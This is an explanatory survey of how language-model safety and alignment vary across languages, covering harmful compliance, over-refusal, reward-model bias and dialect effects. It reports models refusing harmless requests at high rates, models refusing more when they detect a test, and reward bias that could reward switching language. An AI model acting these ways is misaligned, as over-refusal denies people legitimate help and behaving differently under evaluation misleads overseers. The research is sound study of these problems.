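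Bergmanis and colleagues trained TildeOpen and EuroLLM on the same two million translation examples. TildeOpen, which was pretrained on a more even mix of languages, scored 0.834 for translation quality, while EuroLLM scored 0.825. The language mix may not account for the whole difference, because TildeOpen is also the larger model, with 30 billion parameters to EuroLLM's 22 billion.

Results also depend on whether researchers use benchmarks or votes. When Sainz and colleagues added instructions to the Instruct model trained on Basque text, average accuracy rose by at most 1.5 points, but the arena score rose by about 100. Benchmarks mostly test whether a model picks the right answer, while voters read a full reply and notice if it is awkward or ignores part of the request. The two methods still ranked the models similarly (correlation above 0.80), and benchmarks originally written in Basque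 matched the votes especially well.

The limits of benchmarks matter most for languages that have no other evaluations. *Kakugo* (2026) describes machine-generated instruction data and models for 54 low-resource languages. Its tests cover reading comprehension, general knowledge, classification and translation, and some include only a few of the languages. They can show whether a model understands Lao or Guarani, but not whether speakers would find its advice useful.

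### Leading models in smaller languages

Commercial models were already strong in some low-resource languages by late 2024, as the Basque results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet show. In 2025, Wiyono and colleagues found that translating the instructions for judging answers from English into Indonesian lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 69.8% to 63.5%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's only from 74.3% to 73.9%. They suspect that Google's model was trained on instructions in more languages, but neither Google nor OpenAI publishes the data that would confirm this.

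Newer models have since replaced all of these, and there seems to be no published test from 2026 of the leading closed models in low-resource languages. These models are probably better than their predecessors, but how far their performance in those languages still lags behind their performance in English is unknown.

Recent tests show that open models still perform worse in some languages than in others. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, the models scored between 87% and 99% in Amharic, but none reached 70% in Bororo, an Indigenous language of Brazil. Developers of Wolof models still depend partly on machine translation because original text is scarce. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* describes using Google Translate for many of the instructions, with native speakers checking samples. The developers used English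 examples to teach the models to operate other software.

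## Effects on safety and on whose values a model reflects

Alignment data also determines which requests a model refuses and which answers a reward model scores highly. If a language has little of this data, its speakers may get dangerous answers or needless refusals. They may also get answers shaped by what people elsewhere prefer.

### Two kinds of safety error

A model can answer a harmful request, or it can refuse a harmless one. Researchers measure the two errors separately:

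$$\text{harmful compliance} = \frac{\text{harmful requests answered}}{\text{all harmful requests}} \qquad \text{over-refusal} = \frac{\text{harmless requests refused}}{\text{all harmless requests}}$$

A model that refused everything would score a perfect 0% on the first measure and 100% on the second. Some studies report only how often a model refuses harmful requests. In English this is usually enough, because a model that doesn't refuse has almost always complied. In a language the model handles poorly, it may neither refuse nor comply.

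*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) tested four small open models from 2024 in Somali, which has 15 to 20 million native speakers. Each model received 100 harmful requests in both English and Somali, and later 50 harmless requests in Somali. A Claude model sorted most of the answers to the harmful requests. Dahir, a native speaker, labelled the rest and checked a sample. All the figures below are percentages.

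| Model | Harmful, English: refused | Harmful, Somali: refused | Harmful, Somali: complied | Harmful, Somali: unclear | Harmless, Somali: refused | Harmless, Somali: helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 | 4 | 32 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 71 | 12 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 7 | 12 | 81 | 0 | 2 |
| Aya 23 8B | 83 | 5 | 4 | 91 | 34 | 2 |

Every model refused far less often in Somali, but three of the four mostly gave answers that were incoherent, off topic or in another language. Aya 23 complied with fewer harmful requests in Somali than in English (4% versus 17%). Of the 30 Somali answers that counted as compliance, Dahir found only nine coherent, all from Gemma 2, which also gave the most helpful answers to harmless requests. A model needs to write a language fairly well before it can do much harm in it, so improving a model's Somali without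 adding safety data could make it more dangerous.

Aya 23 had the worst over-refusal, turning down a third of the harmless requests. Somali is not among its 23 languages.

### Gaps in newer models

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, compared eight open models on 200 harmful requests in English and on translated versions across 60 languages. Another model judged the answers. They also measured how often the models refused harmless requests with similar wording.

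| Model | Harmful compliance, English | Harmful compliance, translated | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 10.2% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 25.1% |

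Olmo looked perfectly safe when tested only in English, but it complied with more harmful requests in translation. Llama showed the opposite pattern, complying with harmful requests more than twice as often in English as in translation. Qwen3.5 did well at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so a large gap between languages isn't inevitable. GPT-OSS was just as safe in translation but refused nearly a third of the harmless requests.

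The gap also depends on which requests are tested. On a second set of 500 requests, Gemma's harmful compliance rose from 0.8% in English to 3.2% in translation, although it had fallen on the first set. The translated requests were also worded differently from the originals, so language may not account for all of the difference. The over-refusal figures are probably too high, because human raters agreed that a request was harmless in only 65% of the cases they checked.

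Recent models rarely refuse medical questions in any language tested. *HealMed* (2026) reports 400 answers per model to medical questions in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused roughly 16 times in 3,600 answers, and 14 of those refusals were in Zulu (2.0% of questions) or Swahili (1.5%). Over the same number of answers, GPT-5.4 refused about twice and Gemini 3 Flash never refused.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test with much more human checking. Government AI institutes from several countries tested two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages, and reviewers who knew each language decided whether the answers were acceptable. On average, 85.1% of answers were acceptable for one model and 73.7% for the other, and every language came within about 10 to 15% of English. English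 did worse than other languages on privacy, trailing the best language by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

The reviewers noticed that answers in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid direct refusals, which would seem impolite. A test that checks for an explicit "no" could therefore undercount refusals in these languages.

Tests may also make models look safer than they are. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), four models refused more harmful requests when the prompt contained an explicit sign that it was a test. Refusals rose by 14.4 percentage points in Indic languages and by 10.6 in English. If models detect similar signs in ordinary benchmarks, those benchmarks overstate how often models refuse harmful requests in real use, and do so more in Indic languages than in English.

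### Recognising harm without refusing

A model might answer a harmful request in a given language because it misinterpreted the request, which would suggest a shortage of pretraining text in that language. It might also have interpreted the request correctly but not learned to refuse it in that language, which would suggest a problem with the alignment data.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tests these explanations in 23 languages. The models refused fewer harmful requests in languages with fewer resources, while still answering harmless ones. The researchers then measured how well the models' internal activity separated the two kinds of request. They used the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher harm score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Chance is 0.5, and most languages scored above 0.85, including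 some in which the models rarely refused.

This is good evidence that a lack of safety training causes part of the gap. But the internal signal was weaker in languages with fewer resources, so limited pretraining probably contributes too.

Safety training can also work in many languages at once. For the first Aya model, developers used a teacher model to show which requests to refuse and how. Peppin and colleagues report that this reduced harmful answers to adversarial requests by 78 to 89%, as judged by human experts. The Basque models described earlier kept some of the safety training that Meta gave the original Llama.

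English-only training has more mixed effects. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) trained Llama models on different mixes of languages to refuse harmful requests, and graded their answers for correctness from 1 to 5.

| Model and language | Meta's Instruct version | English-only refusal data | Balanced refusal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, French | 3.70 | 4.57 | 3.63 |
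| Llama 8B, German | 3.58 | 2.63 | 2.63 |
| Llama 8B, low-resource average | 2.67 | 1.14 | 1.71 |
| Llama 70B, French | 4.45 | 4.86 | 4.14 |
| Llama 70B, German | 4.62 | 4.63 | 4.52 |
| Llama 70B, low-resource average | 4.01 | 3.48 | 3.31 |

In French, the models trained on English refusals scored higher than Meta's own version, but they scored lower in low-resource languages. A balanced mix limited the drop in scores for the small model but not for the large one. Safety data in more languages therefore does not guarantee better answers in low-resource languages.

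### How gaps in data, testing and reporting reinforce each other

Peppin and colleagues, who work at Cohere, describe a vicious cycle. Developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models, and that text is best in languages those models already handle well. Developers also use models to evaluate answers, and these evaluations are less reliable in languages with little data. This makes progress in those languages harder to measure, so developers have less to guide improvements. Few developers publish which languages they support or how safe a model is in each, so users and governments can't easily see the problem and press for better data.

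In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) found evidence for parts of this cycle in 20 datasets covering Hausa, Swahili or French. They examined each language separately instead of relying on each dataset's overall description. Some items described as written by native speakers were machine translations from English. Dataset creators were also less likely to report annotator agreement for the language with the fewest resources, sometimes because they wanted to limit people's exposure to abusive material.

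One project used the same process to translate text into Hausa and Swahili, but only the Swahili text met the project's own quality threshold. Neither language had any material by native speakers about self-harm or sexual content. A translated test can't fill this gap completely, because people in distress may use local expressions that no English writer would have included.

Onuoha and colleagues connect these gaps to the safety of later models. In an earlier study, a model from 2023 gave unsafe answers to about 83% of adversarial requests in Swahili. A 2026 replication found that developers had largely fixed this weakness, but harder tests in low-resource languages still drew harmful answers in 42 to 71% of cases. Onuoha and colleagues argue that developers fixed what existing datasets made easy to measure. Their audit is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it, because they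 didn't train models on better data.

The joint government test supports the concern about automatic judges, but not a simple link between their reliability and how well-resourced a language is. The judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Swahili was not among the six languages with more than 5% disagreement. The judge often accepted an answer because it opened with a warning, even though harmful details followed. Each language had few reviewers, so some of the variation may come from how strict each reviewer was.

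### Reward models outside English

A reward model trained mostly on English preferences has to score answers in every language the chatbot uses. In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) tested how well 25 models do this. They took pairs of answers from an English benchmark, machine-translated them into 23 languages and removed items that people found badly translated or too specific to English. Each model had to identify the answer people had preferred.

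Chat models acting as judges lost about 3 percentage points of accuracy on average outside English. Models trained specifically to score or rank answers lost more than 8, and the worst lost over 13. Among the ten best models, accuracy fell by about 6 points for ordinary chat, harder chat and safety questions, but only by 2.3 for reasoning, where the correct answer depends less on taste. The drops also differed widely between languages.

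| Model | Type | Best language | Worst language | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Chat model as judge | French, 85.2% | Farsi, 81.9% | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat model as judge | French, 77.6% | Korean, 73.2% | 4.4 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Trained reward model | Spanish, 79.8% | Hebrew, 64.0% | 15.8 |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | Trained reward model | Portuguese, 75.5% | Greek, 60.5% | 15.0 |
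| Tülu 2 13B | Chat model trained directly on preferences | German, 73.6% | Farsi, 57.5% | 16.1 |

These results are from 2024, and *CroCo* (2026) reports that a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, outperforms the models in the original comparison. None of the 23 languages is low-resource by the usual grouping, so the benchmark doesn't test how reward models handle languages such as Yoruba or Malagasy.

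*PRIMEAPE* (2026) includes Yoruba among its seven languages. Two small models acting as judges, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, gave valid verdicts in only 1.9% and 12.9% of Yoruba cases. Averaged over all the judges, however, agreement with human preferences was highest in Hindi and Urdu and lower in English than in Yoruba, so it did not simply follow a language's resources. English may have scored lower because its competing answers were closer in quality and therefore harder to choose between.

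OpenAssistant's rankings also show little sign that a language's share of the data matters here. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used models' internal activity to predict which answers volunteers had preferred in seven of the project's languages. Accuracy was 65% to 69% in all seven, although the final release has 25 times as many messages in Spanish as in Japanese.

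### A bias that accuracy tests miss

A reward model can choose the better answer in every language and still score some languages too generously. Suppose it adds a bonus $b$ to every answer in Ukrainian. The bonus disappears when a test compares two Ukrainian answers:

$$\big(r(x,y_w)+b\big)-\big(r(x,y_l)+b\big)=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$$

The standard loss for training reward models uses the same difference, so the bonus does not change the loss. Collecting more Ukrainian comparisons would therefore not necessarily remove the bonus.

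*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) compared scores for parallel answers from M-RewardBench and found a bias toward lower-resource languages in all eight models it first tested. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic tended to get the highest scores, while English, French and Italian were near the bottom. For reward models, the correlation between a language's score and its share of the web was -0.81. Two later models, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, had the same bias.

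The bias matters when a developer accepts every answer above a fixed score. With the cut-off set at the median, reward models' acceptance rates differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. Skywork-Llama-8B picked the better safety answer 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but it accepted 23% of English answers and 67% of Ukrainian ones. A safety filter built this way would let more harmful Ukrainian text through. During training, the bias could also reward a chatbot for changing language instead of improving its answer.

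Zhou and colleagues suspect that reward models score answers more leniently when their uncertainty is higher. Scores rose with uncertainty, but differences between languages remained after the researchers controlled for it. M-RewardBench relies on machine translation, so the answers did not match exactly across languages, though it isn't obvious why translation errors would raise scores.

### Dialects and opinions

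Alignment can also favour some speakers of a language over others. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared nine open models at different stages of training. One test used conversations between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English playing a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word. The models read the conversations and had to guess the word.

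Before alignment, the base model Mistral guessed about 8% of the words in a word-guessing game, whether it was played in American, Nigerian or Indian English. The instruction training that turned Mistral into OpenChat raised accuracy by 36.3 percentage points for American English, 27.9 for Nigerian and 20.3 for Indian. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1% to as much as 17.1%. However, the base model guessed so few words that it had little room to show a gap, so alignment may have revealed an existing weakness with Indian and Nigerian English instead of creating one.

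Ryan and colleagues also compared the models' answers with opinion surveys from seven countries, measuring how much more closely the answers matched those of respondents in the United States than those of respondents elsewhere. For Llama 2, alignment increased the US lead over Jordan from 0.3% to 4.5% and over China from 1.4% to 3.1%. The base model's answers were 2.5% closer to Nigerians' than to Americans', but the chat version's were 3.5% closer to Americans'. The other models moved in the same direction. The closeness of their answers to Germans' and Australians', relative to Americans', did not change significantly.

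### Language share or the people behind the data?

The share of English in the data doesn't explain the shift in opinions well. About 13.1% of Tülu 2's instruction data was in languages other than English, compared with about 0.1% of Zephyr's, yet both models moved towards American opinions.

The identity of human annotators isn't a sufficient explanation either. Only Llama 2 Chat learned from human preferences, while the other three finished chat models learned from GPT-4's preferences. Human annotators may still have influenced those three indirectly, through GPT-4's training or human-written instruction data.

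A chatbot doesn't always reflect the opinions of the reward model used to train it. Ryan and colleagues used the reward model for Starling, a chatbot built on OpenChat, to score countries on 554 questions, such as which has the best flag. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with American opinion in a 2017 Gallup poll. But Starling itself ranked countries much as OpenChat had. Preference training seems to have had little effect on questions outside its data, leaving the pretrained model's opinions in place.

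Ryan and colleagues worked with finished models, so they couldn't change one source of data while holding the others fixed. A stronger test would be to train copies of one model on preferences from different groups. No such test seems to exist for OpenAssistant, whose survey respondents were mostly young men, or for the Aya languages with a single writer. One person can noticeably affect what a dataset contains. In SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of factual knowledge, Zahra and colleagues traced 117 questions about the founding dates of Colombian towns to one contributor.

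A language's share of the training data seems to explain a model's ability in that language better than it explains the model's opinions. Tülu's developers meant to build an English assistant, but the model improved in all nine languages on a reading test and in six of nine on a test of finding answers in a passage. Zephyr got significantly worse in six of nine on the second test. Ryan and colleagues attribute Tülu's gains to its non-English data, about 83% of which came from shared ChatGPT conversations and 7% from OpenAssistant. Only 71 of Tülu's roughly 1.3 million training examples were in Bengali, and its Bengali got worse on the second test. Tülu's gains are weaker evidence for English-only alignment than they first appear, because its supposedly English data was multilingual.

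### Different values in different languages

A single model can also express different values depending on the user's language. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) sampled 309,815 conversations involving subjective tasks, such as asking for advice, in the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. A Claude model labelled the values in each answer, and the study adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

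Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it used more humor and affirmed people's ideas more often. In English and Russian it was more likely to challenge assumptions and ask for evidence. The researchers give the example of two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality.

Anthropic suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with more data, but it hasn't tested this. The differences between languages could also reflect local manners or the kinds of writing available in each language. The labelling model may also have judged warmth differently from one language to another, as reward models do when they judge quality. Anthropic doesn't yet know how much of the variation users would want to keep.

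### Writing safety data with local experts

Google's Amplify Initiative focuses more on who writes the data. *Amplify Initiative* (Rashid, 2025) describes a pilot with Makerere University in Uganda that collected 8,091 adversarial queries (questions likely to draw an unsafe answer from a model). The queries are in English and six African languages, including Luganda, Swahili, Chichewa and Pidgin English.

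The organisers first chose subjects that mattered in the region, then invited people with professional or academic experience in them, such as health workers and teachers. They trained 259 experts in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria and Uganda through workshops and an Android app. Of these, 155 went on to write queries, averaging 52 each. The app warned them when a query was off topic or too similar to an existing one, and they labelled each query by subject and by the groups it concerned. Regional partners then checked the queries for fluency and local relevance. Contributors received rewards suited to their country, such as payment, certificates and credit as authors.

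Health was the largest subject, with 2,076 queries, followed by education with 1,469. One query is about a type of clay that some Ugandan women eat during pregnancy, which can be dangerous. A model whose training data never mentioned the practice might give harmful advice about it.

The Aya project made a similar but more general dataset with paid native speakers of eight languages, most of them widely spoken. The speakers marked each harmful request as either harmful everywhere or harmful because of local history or culture. A developer can use these labels to check whether safety training carries over only for the harms that English data already covers.

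Amplify's experts are better placed than anonymous volunteers to spot dangerous medical or legal advice, but they represent professionals more than the general public. The pilot collected questions without model answers, so developers can use them directly to test a model, but to train one they must still decide what a good answer would be, preferably with people who know the local situation. Google plans to extend the project to Brazil and India, where experts may also correct answers written by its Gemini model.
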